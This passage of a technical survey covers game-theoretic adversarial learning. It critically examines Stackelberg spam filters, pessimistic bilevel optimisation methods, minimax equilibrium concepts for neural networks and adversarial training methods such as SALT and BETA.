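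Naveiro and Ríos Insua tested the backward method on 4,898 white wines, each described by 11 measurements. In their scenario, a wine producer predicts quality by regression, and a rival alters the measurements to push every prediction towards zero. The learner trains on two-thirds of the wines, and the rival then sees the weights and attacks the rest. As the rival cared more about the predictions, the error of ordinary ridge regression grew, while the Stackelberg learner's error stayed almost constant.

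The Stackelberg learner knew the rival's cost function exactly, and the researchers left uncertainty about that function to future work. The test also used squared losses and a squared transformation cost, for which the best response has a formula. The 100 simulated steps were therefore unnecessary, and the researchers could have used the formula to check their accuracy.

They considered the forward method impractical here because the adversary controlled 35,893 numbers. Since there were only 11 weights, the forward method would have needed about 11 times as much computation as the backward method, but it would have stored 11 copies of the data instead of 100.

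### When a zero gradient is not enough

Both methods look for a point where the gradient of the sender's cost is zero. If that cost is convex, every such point is a best response. Otherwise, such a point may be only a local minimum, or even a maximum.

A spammer who gains nothing from a blocked message, whatever its score, has a non-convex cost. Suppose the filter blocks a message when its single feature is positive. The feature starts at 2, and the sender's cost is roughly 1 for a blocked message plus a penalty for the change:

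$$\theta_G(\dot x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5\dot x}}+0.1\,(\dot x-2)^2.$$

The gradient is zero at three points:

| Feature value | Sender's cost | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0.69 | Best response: the message gets through |
| 0.54 | 1.15 | Local maximum |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | Local minimum: almost no change, and the message is blocked |

If the learner replaces the spammer's problem with the condition that its gradient is zero, the learner can choose among all three stationary points, and would choose the one where the spammer does nothing. Unrolling leads to the same error, since gradient descent from 2 stays there. The implicit formula is correct near −0.42, but a small change in the filter can make the spammer's loss slightly higher for rewriting the message than for leaving it alone. The best response then jumps to the other minimum, and the learner's loss has no derivative at the jump.

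The value-function reformulation avoids the problem by comparing costs instead of gradients:

$$S(w)=\{\dot x:\ \theta_G(w,\dot x)\le\varphi(w)\},\qquad \varphi(w)=\min_{\dot x}\theta_G(w,\dot x).$$

In the example, $\varphi$ is 0.69 and only the first point qualifies. This definition needs no convexity, but computing $\varphi(w)$ requires finding the sender's global minimum for every filter the learner considers. The constraint also causes problems for standard solvers. No response can give the sender a loss below $\varphi(w)$, so the usual regularity conditions fail, as Stein and Zemkoho (2026) note in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*.

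### A sender who controls a distribution

Benfield and colleagues built their 2024 classifier on the value function. They represent a message by which of 1,000 common words it contains. Yes-or-no features do not suit gradient methods, so their sender chooses a distribution over messages instead of the messages themselves. For each word, the computer draws a random number $v$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a feature value:

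$$t(v,\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(\alpha(v-\beta))+1\big].$$

If $\alpha$ is large, the value is close to 0 when $v$ is below $\beta$ and close to 1 when $v$ is above it, so $\beta$ is approximately the share of generated messages without the word. The sender controls $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every word, and $\nu$ denotes all of these parameters together. The learner minimises its logistic loss on the old and generated data combined, and the sender minimises the same loss on its own data with the labels swapped.

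This sender faces no penalty for transforming its message, so its ideal message contains every innocent-looking word and no suspicious one. It can approach that message but never produce it, because $t$ never reaches 0 or 1. The sender therefore has no best response to any filter with a nonzero weight, and the learner's problem as written has no solution, although rounding on a computer hides this.

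The paper's argument that the sender has several best responses is also weaker than it seems. For a single generated message, replacing $(\alpha,\beta)$ with $(-\alpha,\,2v-\beta)$ leaves the sender's cost unchanged. With $v=0.5$, for example, $(10,\,0.3)$ and $(-10,\,0.7)$ both give a feature value of 0.98. But the two settings produce identical data, so the learner's loss is the same whichever one the sender picks. The pessimistic reading matters only if the learner's loss differs between tied responses.

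### More equations than unknowns

To find a filter, Benfield and colleagues derive conditions for an optimum and solve

$$\nabla_w\theta_L=0,\qquad \nabla_\nu\theta_L-\zeta^2\,\nabla_\nu\theta_G=0,\qquad \nabla_\nu\theta_G=0.$$

They added the third condition themselves because the first two do not ensure that the sender's response is optimal. This condition again requires only a zero gradient, so a response that is only a local minimum, or even a maximum, can satisfy the system. The value function was meant to exclude such responses.

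With 1,000 words, there are 5,000 equations for 3,001 unknowns. The extra equations are not all redundant, so they restrict the possible solutions. The third condition removes $\zeta$ from the second, which becomes $\nabla_\nu\theta_L=0$, so the sender's data must be stationary for both players' costs at once.

The system can have no solution, as the one-point regression example shows. There, the first and third conditions hold together only at the Nash equilibrium, where the weight is 1 and the feature is 0.5. The learner's cost has a slope of −1 in the feature at that point, so the second condition fails. The Stackelberg filter does not satisfy the first condition, because the learner gives up some accuracy to influence the adversary's response.

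The conditions lack the term $B^\top H^{-1}\nabla_{\dot x}\theta_L$ from the implicit formula. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions from earlier work that include this effect. Without constraints, those conditions reduce to setting the implicit gradient to zero.

The term disappears in the 2024 derivation because of an assumption that the sender's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest best response. A smooth cost without constraints rises much more slowly near its minimum. For example, moving 0.01 from the minimum of $\dot x^2$ raises the cost by only 0.0001. Such a cost can satisfy the assumption only where the sender is indifferent to every small change.

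Benfield and colleagues look for a solution with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which minimises the sum of squares of all the equations. If $\Phi$ is the vector of their left-hand sides and $J$ its matrix of derivatives, each step $d$ solves

$$(J^\top J+\eta I)\,d=-J^\top\Phi.$$

A large $\eta$ gives short steps, and the researchers divide it by ten when progress slows. Such methods may stop where the sum of squares is small but not zero. In the experiments they plotted, however, the sum fell to the target of $10^{-8}$.

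The generator's steepness, which starts at $\alpha=1{,}000$, may explain this success. At that value, the feature value hardly depends on $\beta$ unless the random draw lies within about 0.01 of $\beta$. Where no draw is that close, both gradients with respect to $\nu$ are nearly zero. The solver can therefore satisfy 4,000 of the equations without moving the sender far, and the remaining 1,000 describe ordinary logistic regression on the combined old and generated data.

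This would also fit their finding that the results depend heavily on the starting value of $\beta$. The best results came from initializing it with the word frequencies in a random sample of real messages. The printed rule for doing this is probably a slip, because it sets $\beta$ to the share of messages that contain the word, while $\beta$ is the share that do not. Under the printed rule, a word found in 5% of the sample would appear in 95% of the generated messages.

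### Results on later spam and reviews

The first test used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, collected for the TREC spam tracks. The second used 3,185,845 Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014, some of them fake. In both, the researchers trained the filters on the oldest 2,000 items and tested them on each later year separately. They scored the filters by $P_4$, which combines the error rates for both classes and is zero for a filter that labels everything as spam.

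| Data | Compared with ordinary logistic regression | Compared with the 2011 Stackelberg filter |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | Generally worse up to 2001, better in later years | Better from 2003 in every year, for at least one setting |
| Amazon | Worse or equal in 2004 and 2005, better in later years | Worse from 2004 to 2006, then at least equal for one or more settings, and better for all settings from 2012 to 2014 |

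The settings differ in how much data the sender generates, from 5% to 25% of the number of spam messages or fake reviews in the training set. The smallest amounts worked best. On TREC, 25% gave the worst result in every year but one.

"At least one setting" is a generous standard, because it allows the best of the new filter's seven settings to be chosen after the test scores are known. The results from 2012 to 2014 are more convincing, since the new filter won at every setting. As in the tests of 2011 and 2012, nobody was evading these particular filters. The researchers did not report a comparison with the same filter trained on the starting data, before the sender optimised anything, which would have shown how much the game contributed.

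### Keeping the message recognisable

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, by four of the same researchers, limits how the sender can manipulate data. To show how an unrestricted sender ends up with nonsense, they trained a small filter on two emails, using the language model BERT to turn each text into a vector. The spam email read "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it".

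| New version | Cosine similarity to the original | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| A string of random letters | 0.735 | 0.443 |

An unrestricted sender would choose the random letters, which would earn a real spammer nothing. (The paper describes the reworded email as evading the filter. By its own loss formula, though, a loss of 0.869 means a 58% probability of spam.)

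The model therefore requires each new vector to point in nearly the same direction as the old one:

$$\frac{\dot x_i^\top x_i}{\|\dot x_i\|\,\|x_i\|}\ \ge\ \delta.$$

With $\delta=0.9$, the rewording is allowed and the random letters are not. The set of allowed vectors is not convex in general, so the 2011 method does not apply. The Levenberg–Marquardt method again solves a system of optimality conditions, now with multipliers for the similarity limits.

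Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, and nothing else in the model limits it. If some allowed direction has a negative score, the sender can keep lowering its loss by lengthening the vector. If every allowed direction has a positive score, the sender can keep lowering its loss by shrinking the vector towards zero, but the model excludes zero itself. So, except in borderline cases, this sender has no best response either. Real text vectors cannot grow without limit, so a bound on length would be a natural addition.

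In this model, the sender can have several best responses to a filter, but they all give the learner the same loss. The proof that there can be several shifts value from one feature to another while keeping the score $w^\top x$ the same. Both players' losses depend on a message only through its score, and the sender always wants the lowest score the limit allows. The pessimistic and optimistic readings therefore give the same result.

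The experiments used the same TREC emails and the Amazon reviews up to 2012, with BERT vectors of 512 numbers. The sender controlled between one and ten messages, and $\delta$ was 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. The best restricted filter for each year beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. It also beat the 2011 filter in every year except 2006 on TREC. Choosing the best filter separately for each test year again overstates the method's performance.

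Results over 100 random starting points are more informative. The restricted filter's scores varied much less than those of the unrestricted one, which takes many attempts to train well. Of the three thresholds, $\delta=0.9$ consistently gave the lowest median score, which supports the argument that too much freedom makes the simulated sender unrealistic.

However, the median restricted filter hardly differed from ordinary logistic regression. With two messages and $\delta=0.999$, the distance between their scores was about 0.014 over all test years combined. The solver starts from the ordinary filter's weights, so some of the consistency may come from staying near that starting point.

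### A single loop

The Levenberg–Marquardt method needs second derivatives and solves a large linear system at every step. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, proposed a method called SiPBA that uses only first derivatives. It rewrites the learner's worst case over the sender's best responses with a second copy of the sender's data, $z$:

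$$\max_{\dot x\in S(w)}\theta_L(w,\dot x)=\min_z\,\max_{\dot x}\,\big\{\theta_L(w,\dot x):\ \theta_G(w,\dot x)\le\theta_G(w,z)\big\}.$$

The copy $z$ searches for the sender's lowest cost, which replaces the unknown value function. The other copy, $\dot x$, searches for the response that hurts the learner most among those that cost the sender no more than $z$ does. The method then turns the constraint into a penalty and adds two smoothing terms:

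$$\theta_L(w,\dot x)-\rho\big[\theta_G(w,\dot x)-\theta_G(w,z)\big]+\frac{\sigma}{2}\|z\|^2-\sigma\,\dot x^\top z.$$

Each round takes one step up in $\dot x$, one step down in $z$, and one step down in $w$ along

$$\nabla_w\theta_L(w,\dot x)-\rho\big[\nabla_w\theta_G(w,\dot x)-\nabla_w\theta_G(w,z)\big].$$

The bracketed term replaces the second derivatives in the implicit formula. Without the smoothing terms, the gradient in the one-point example at $w=0.80$ is 0.274 for $\rho=10$ and 0.264 for $\rho=100$, close to the exact value of 0.263.

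In theory, $\rho$ grows without limit and $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, so the solutions of the smoothed problem approach those of the original. With the recommended settings, $\rho$ rises only from 10 to 11 over 20,000 rounds, so in practice the method solves an approximation with a nearly constant penalty. On an artificial problem with 100 variables per player, it reached the required accuracy in about one second in all ten runs. The two earlier gradient methods took 4 and 87 seconds. Two methods that solve the optimality conditions took 23 seconds or more and succeeded in only one run out of ten.

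### Filters that move between collections

The spam test measured how well a filter trained on one collection works on others. The model behind the SiPBA filter penalizes the sender only for changes along the 100 principal components of the training mail, the directions in which messages vary most. For comparison, Cao and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers and the 2011 model, which penalizes every change. The table gives each filter's average accuracy, in percent, on the three collections it had not trained on, calculated from Cao and colleagues' results.

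| Filter | Trained on TREC 2006 | Trained on TREC 2007 | Trained on Enron-Spam | Trained on Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiPBA, hinge loss | 81.8 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| SiPBA, logistic loss | 79.3 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 66.6 |
| 2011 model, hinge loss | 82.4 | 51.3 | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| 2011 model, logistic loss | 78.9 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 76.2 | 44.3 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
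| Ordinary logistic regression | 66.8 | 44.9 | 63.2 | 39.9 |

Both game models beat the ordinary classifiers in every column, sometimes by more than 20 points. The two game models differ little with the logistic loss, but SiPBA is clearly better with the hinge loss in three of the four columns.

The large gaps come mostly from ordinary classifiers that gave nearly every message the same label. Those trained on TREC 2007, which is two-thirds spam, labelled nearly all mail from other datasets as spam, so they were only 17% accurate on Ling-Spam, where 17% of messages are spam. Logistic regression trained on Ling-Spam labelled nearly everything as legitimate.

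A badly placed threshold could cause this without any evasion by spammers. The ordinary classifiers came from a standard software package that by default adds to the score a constant reflecting the share of spam in the training data. The game models' formulas have no such constant. A fairer test would first adjust every filter's threshold.

The choice of transformation cost may also matter more than the game. If the sender is penalized only for changes along 100 components, it can change everything else without penalty. With the hinge loss, the sender gains nothing more once a message is classified as legitimate by a sufficient margin, so it has many best responses with different scores. The pessimistic reading therefore matters here, unlike in the two models of Benfield and his co-authors. If nothing else limits the features, the worst of these responses gives the learner an unbounded loss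 unless the filter uses only those 100 components. An ordinary classifier restricted to the same components might transfer equally well, but the test did not include one.

The method's guarantees do not cover the spam test. They require the learner's loss to be strongly concave in the sender's data, meaning that it curves downward everywhere, but the hinge and logistic losses are convex.

### Successors in 2026

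The 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues adds a third smoothing term, which relaxes this requirement to ordinary concavity. The relaxed requirement still excludes the two spam losses. The paper also introduces a version that estimates gradients from random samples, for problems too large to process in full at every step. Its spam results are identical to those in the 2025 paper, but the descriptions of the data differ. The 2025 paper allowed up to 9,000 terms, while the 2026 paper reports 500 training emails and up to 3,000 terms. Both descriptions can be right only if dropping rare terms left fewer than 3,000.

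The sampling version was tested on a bike-rental problem, in which a model predicts hourly demand and a planner picks a quantity that would be optimal if the prediction were right. Any quantity within a tolerance of the predicted demand is equally good for the planner, so a wider tolerance creates more ties. Averaged over five tolerances, the worst-case cost was 1,551 for the pessimistic method and 1,698 for an optimistic one. But the gap was still 140 at a tolerance of zero, where the planner has only one best choice and assumptions about ties make no difference. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the training algorithm.

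Stein and Zemkoho instead use duality to turn the maximum over the follower's best responses into a minimum, much as in the worst-case support vector machines. The whole problem then becomes a single minimisation without a value function. If the follower's problem is linear and the leader's cost is quadratic, and concave in the follower's variables, existing software can solve the resulting quadratic program. They conclude that pessimistic problems need not be harder than optimistic ones. For a spam filter, the shape of the loss is again the obstacle, because the cost of a learner with a logistic or hinge loss is not concave in the sender's data.

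## Deep networks and non-convex losses, 2018 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a linear score, $w^\top x$. A neural network's score, $f_w(x)$, is nonlinear in both the weights and the features. Researchers therefore looked for weaker kinds of equilibrium that still apply to networks, and for training methods that reach them.

### Which proofs fail

When the learner is a deep network, its cost is no longer convex in the weights. For example, a network with two weights in a row gives an input $x$ the score $w_1w_2x$. For a spam message with $x=2$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give a score of 2 and a logistic loss of 0.13. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, the loss is 0.69, but a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. A strong enough penalty on the weights might restore convexity, but the best network would then ignore its input, because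 the cost has zero slope at $(0,0)$ for any training data and a convex cost is lowest where its slope is zero.

The 2012 existence proof relies on convexity to give each player a single best response that changes continuously, and the uniqueness proof also needs cost functions that curve upward. The 2011 Stackelberg reduction fails because it relies on all messages moving along $w$, whereas with a network the most useful direction differs between messages and changes as a message moves.

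The adversary's best response can also jump when the learner's choice changes slightly. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example $0.2\,w\delta-\cos\delta$, which the learner minimises over $w$ and the adversary maximises over a perturbation $\delta$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The best attack is close to $\pi$ if $w$ is slightly above zero and close to $-\pi$ if it is slightly below. The learner's best choice is $w=0$, where the attack jumps. The slope in $w$ there is about 0.63 for the attack at $\pi$ and −0.63 for the attack at $-\pi$, so a method that searches for a zero gradient will not identify the solution.

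### One small game

Another function from the same paper, with limits added, is enough to compare the proposed solutions:

$$f(w,\delta)=-w^2+5w\delta-\delta^2,\qquad -1\le w\le1,\quad -1\le\delta\le1.$$

The learner again minimises $f$ and the adversary maximises it. This game has no pure Nash equilibrium. The learner's best response to any positive $\delta$ is $w=-1$, the adversary's best response to that is $\delta=-1$, the learner then prefers $w=1$, and so on in a cycle. If $\delta=0$, the learner prefers $w=1$ or $w=-1$, and the adversary then does better by moving away from zero.

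If the learner commits first, its best choice is $w=0$, which gives a loss of 0. The adversary replies to weights up to 0.4 in size with $\delta=2.5w$, which gives the learner a loss of $5.25w^2$, and larger weights give an even higher loss. Jin and colleagues call the pair $w=0$, $\delta=0$ a global minimax point, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game. They note that such a point always exists if $f$ is continuous and both action sets are compact, but that finding one is NP-hard in general. This is why they and others turned to local solutions, which a gradient method may be able to find.

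At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own action. The pair $(0,0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with $\delta$ fixed at 0 the learner minimizes $-w^2$, which decreases as $w$ moves away from 0 in either direction. No other pair is a local Nash equilibrium either.

Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point, which lets the adversary reply. The perturbation $\delta^*$ must be a local maximum of $f(w^*,\delta)$, and $w^*$ must be a local minimum of

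$$g_\epsilon(w)=\max_{|\delta-\delta^*|\le\epsilon}f(w,\delta)$$

for every small enough $\epsilon$. If both gradients are zero and $f$ curves downward in $\delta$, a sufficient condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w^2}-\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial\delta}\Big(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\delta\,\partial w}>0.$$

At $(0,0)$ the left-hand side is $-2+25/2=10.5$. The first term is negative, but the second, which accounts for the adversary's reply, is larger in magnitude. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point. Local minimax points need not exist, but Jin and colleagues proved that a global minimax point is also local if, for instance, $f$ is strongly concave in the adversary's action.

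*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) defines the differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which also covers games that are not zero-sum. The follower's cost must have zero slope and upward curvature in the follower's own action, and the leader's cost, with the follower's reply substituted in, must have zero slope and upward curvature in the leader's action. In a zero-sum game, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a local minimax point that passes the test above. For the function $\sin(w+\delta)$, any pair with $w+\delta=\pi/2$ is a local minimax point, because the adversary can undo every small change in $w$. But this also makes the learner's worst-case cost constant in $w$, so it lacks the required upward curvature and the pair is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

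A local solution can be much worse than the global one. For example, the false minimum in the one-point regression game with a penalty of $0.01w^2$ meets every condition that Fiez and colleagues set for a local solution.

In the small game, the learner can do better with a mixed strategy than with any fixed weight, but only if the adversary cannot see which weight the learner has drawn. If the learner plays $w=1$ or $w=-1$ with equal probability, its expected loss is $-1-\delta^2$. The adversary's best response is $\delta=0$, against which the two weights do equally well. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium with a loss of −1, compared with 0 for the best fixed weight.

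Meunier and colleagues' theorem on approximate mixed equilibria does not assume convexity, so it applies to neural networks. The loss must be bounded and take the higher value wherever it jumps, as the zero-one loss does. An exact equilibrium exists if the learner randomizes over a finite set of classifiers.

### What gradient methods reach

The simplest method for such games is gradient descent ascent, in which the learner steps down the slope of $f$ and the adversary steps up it. For the same slope, the adversary's step is $\gamma$ times as large as the learner's. In the small game with very small steps, the players spiral in to $(0,0)$ if $\gamma$ is above 1, circle it if $\gamma$ equals 1, and spiral away if $\gamma$ is below 1.

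Jin and colleagues proved that, as $\gamma$ grows without bound, the stable points of the method are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the adversary's curvature vanishes in some direction. For any fixed $\gamma$, however, there are functions for which the method settles at a point that is not a local minimax point, and others for which it moves away from one.

Fiez and colleagues instead gave the leader the full derivative, which includes the effect of its action on the follower's reply. In the small game this derivative is $10.5w$ whatever the adversary does, so the learner moves toward zero without circling. They proved that in zero-sum games every stable point of this method is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, and that the method converges if it starts close enough to one. The follower must reply optimally or learn much faster than the leader. For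 games that are not zero-sum, they proved that the method in general converges to some stable point, and gave a separate guarantee for starts near a stable equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues bounded how far their algorithm can be from the best mixture of $L$ given classifiers after $T$ rounds. If losses are at most $M$ and attacks are within $e$ of the worst case, the gap is at most $2e+2M\sqrt{L/T}$. With four classifiers, losses of at most 1 and perfect attacks, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 only after 160,000 rounds. It covers the choice of the mixture's probabilities but not the training of the networks.

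| Solution | In the small game | Always exists? | What gradient methods reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Nash | None | No | Descent ascent can settle there, but also elsewhere |
| Local minimax | $(0,0)$ | No | The stable points of descent ascent as $\gamma$ grows, apart from degenerate cases |
| Differential Stackelberg | $(0,0)$ | No | All stable points of the leader's full-derivative method, in zero-sum games |
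| Global minimax | $(0,0)$, cost 0 | Yes, for continuous $f$ and compact sets | No general guarantee |
| Mixed Nash | $w=\pm1$ equally often, $\delta=0$, cost −1 | Approximately, for bounded losses | The best mix of a finite list, given near-perfect attacks |

### Adversarial training as a Stackelberg game

Adversarial training is a common way of hardening neural networks against small, deliberate changes to their inputs. In the form that Madry and co-authors published in 2018, it aims to solve

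$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of training examples, the algorithm takes several gradient steps to find harmful perturbations, then one step to improve the weights against them. It uses the formula for worst-case training, in which the learner moves first, as Jin and colleagues point out.

The update treats the perturbation as fixed. In a zero-sum game, this is harmless if the worst attack is unique. A small shift away from it changes the loss only to second order, so the adversary's reply does not affect the gradient. In the small game at $w=0.2$, the worst attack is $\delta=0.5$, and the slope with $\delta$ held fixed is 2.1, the same as the slope of $5.25w^2$.

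Jin and colleagues proved that gradient descent against attacks that nearly maximize the loss converges to nearly stationary points of the worst-case loss. Over $T$ steps, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, down to a floor that depends on how far the attacks fall short of the maximum. The proof assumes a smooth loss. With a real network, the learner usually also cannot tell how close its attacks come to the maximum.

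### Mixtures of networks

Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure equilibrium exists when the adversary is penalized for each attack, either for every example it changes or for the distance it moves them. Such an adversary leaves an example alone when no allowed change would get it misclassified, so it attacks only near the boundary between the classes. The learner's best reply is to reverse its decisions there, which creates a new boundary to attack. Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some mixture does better against this adversary. The mixture combines the original classifier with the best reply to the optimal attack on it, and uses the original more often.

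They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour images in 10 and 100 classes. They trained one network adversarially and a second on images altered to fool the first, then used the second network 20% of the time. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The entries are accuracies in percent.

| Collection | Adversarial training, no attack | Mixture, no attack | Adversarial training, attack | Mixture, attack |
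|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83 | 80 | 42 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58 | 56 | 26 | 40 |

Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on CIFAR-10. Their mixtures of two to four networks were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, and training took 4 to 12 times as long. They trained all the networks against attacks on the whole mixture, and evaluated the mixture with a stronger suite of attacks that restarted five times. The difference in attacks may explain part of the difference in benefit, since weaker attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Pinot and colleagues warn that their method has no certified accuracy.

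In a small example from Meunier and colleagues, choosing at random between two classifiers reduces the error under attack, but the result depends heavily on which classifiers are available. Half of the data belong to one class and sit at 0. The other half belong to a second class and are split between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns only points below −0.5 to the second class, and the other assigns only points above 0.5. Under attack, each classifier alone is always wrong, while choosing between them with equal probability is wrong 75% of the time. However, a classifier that gave every point the same label would be wrong only 50% of the time.

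### Best responses that never settle

Adversarial training updates the learner in small steps. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that instead retrains fully against each attack. The learner fits a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a squared penalty, so its problem is convex. The adversary can shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$. Features are independent within each class, and feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other.

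Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_j|\le\epsilon$, because the adversary can then push its mean to zero or past it. Suppose $\mu_j=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.02$. If the learner gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary moves its mean to −0.01, and retraining makes the weight negative. The adversary then raises the mean to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. They proved that with enough such features and a large enough penalty, the weights never converge.

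Yet this game has a pure Nash equilibrium, and all its equilibria have the same classifier, which gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The adversary keeps these weights at zero by shifting each feature's mean to exactly zero, so that the feature carries no information on average. A larger shift, like that of the worst-case attack, would make the feature informative again, with the opposite sign.

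This is consistent with the work of Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the adversary for its attacks. At the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues, the adversary alters features that the classifier ignores, which gains it nothing. Even a tiny penalty for changing the data would make it stop, and the learner would then want to use those features again. Spammers and malware writers do spend resources on changes, so this equilibrium is a poor guide to their behavior.

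The learner can avoid the cycle by putting the formula for the worst attack into its own objective, as the worst-case support vector machines do. Balcan and colleagues compared this direct method with full alternation on artificial data with 2,000 features, where one robust feature matched the label 70% of the time and the rest were non-robust. Alternation produced a classifier that was 100% accurate without an attack but had no guaranteed accuracy under one. The direct method produced one that was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

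In another experiment, linear classifiers learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, with five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% for the direct method and 20% for alternation. With only one step per round, the two methods performed about equally well. Alternation therefore fails because it responds too fully to the last attack. Ordinary adversarial training takes one step per batch, so it is much less exposed to this problem.

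### A leader who differentiates through the attack

Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, argue that the usual training algorithm treats both players as equals because neither anticipates the other. Their method, SALT, is designed to make the learner the leader. It unrolls a few steps of the attack, as Naveiro and Ríos Insua did, so that the gradient includes a term for how the weights affect the attack.

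The min-max formula already describes a game in which the learner leads, and the extra term vanishes when the attack is exact. The extra term matters here because the attack stops before it reaches the maximum. In the small game at $w=0.2$, one step of size 0.1 from zero gives $\delta=0.1$. The slope with $\delta$ fixed is then 0.1, and the extra term adds 0.4, for a total of 0.5. SALT computes this total, which is the correct gradient for a learner facing this weak attacker, but the correct gradient against the strongest attacker is 2.1.

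A weak attacker is an advantage for Zuo and colleagues, who wanted language models that do better on ordinary text. They used perturbations to keep a model's predictions from changing abruptly. Since words are discrete, they perturbed the vectors that represent them. The table shows translation quality as BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, averaged over three runs.

| Model | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English |
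|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Best earlier adversarial method | 31.6 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, SALT raised the average score of the smaller version of the 2018 model BERT to 84.5, above the 84.0 of the larger version with ordinary training. These scores are for unaltered text, so they do not show whether the Stackelberg gradient makes a model harder to attack.

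### An attacker with a different objective

The adversary in the min-max formula maximises the learner's training loss, but a real attacker wants the learner to make a mistake. Robey, Latorre and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that these goals can diverge. Training losses such as the cross-entropy are smooth upper bounds on the zero-one loss. The learner can safely minimise such a bound because doing so also limits the zero-one loss, but an adversary that maximises it may raise the bound without causing any errors.

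An example based on theirs has ten classes and two possible attacks on an image. The cross-entropy here is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

| Attack | Probability of true class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.18 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.03 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy chooses A and fails, although B would have worked.

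Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the margin by which some wrong class beats the true one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_w(x+\delta)_j-f_w(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

If the maximum is positive, the attack causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed attack can. The learner still minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked examples, so the two objectives are no longer exact opposites. The BETA algorithm runs one attack for each wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the strongest.

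They report that BETA matched AutoAttack, a more complex suite of attacks, in tests on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Training with BETA gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, but without robust overfitting, in which accuracy on new images under attack falls late in training. A thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the argument and still describes the robustness as "competitive" on CIFAR-10. The case for the new formulation therefore rests more on the theory and the lack of robust overfitting than on higher accuracy.

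The paper's conclusion that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" is too strong. The highest cross-entropy over all attacks is still at least as large as the highest zero-one loss, so a low worst-case training loss still limits the errors an attacker can cause. The bound is looser, at 3.18 instead of 1.03 in the example. The problem disappears with only two classes, because the logistic loss rises exactly when the margin of the wrong class rises. The objection therefore matters for image classifiers with many classes but not for spam filters.

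This non-zero-sum game also differs from those of Brückner and his co-authors because the attacker's only aim is to cause errors. The underlying contest is still zero-sum, and the players' objectives differ only because the learner needs a smooth loss.

### When a larger model does worse

*Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) showed that a richer class of models can leave the learner worse off at a Nash equilibrium than a smaller class would. This can't happen in ordinary learning with unlimited data, because the learner can always pick a model from the smaller class.

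In the one-point regression game with its original penalty of $0.25w^2$, the Nash equilibrium with unrestricted weights is $w=1$, and the learner's cost is 0.50. If the learner can only use weights up to 0.642, the data generator, knowing this, changes the feature less, to 0.71. The learner's best response would be a weight of 0.94 without the limit, so it uses 0.642, and its cost falls to 0.40.

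The smaller model class works as a commitment because it stops the learner from reacting in ways the data generator would anticipate and punish. The best restriction gives the learner exactly its Stackelberg cost, since the data generator still best-responds to the learner's model at any restricted equilibrium. The restriction changes the data generator's behaviour only if the data generator knows about it and believes the learner will keep to it.

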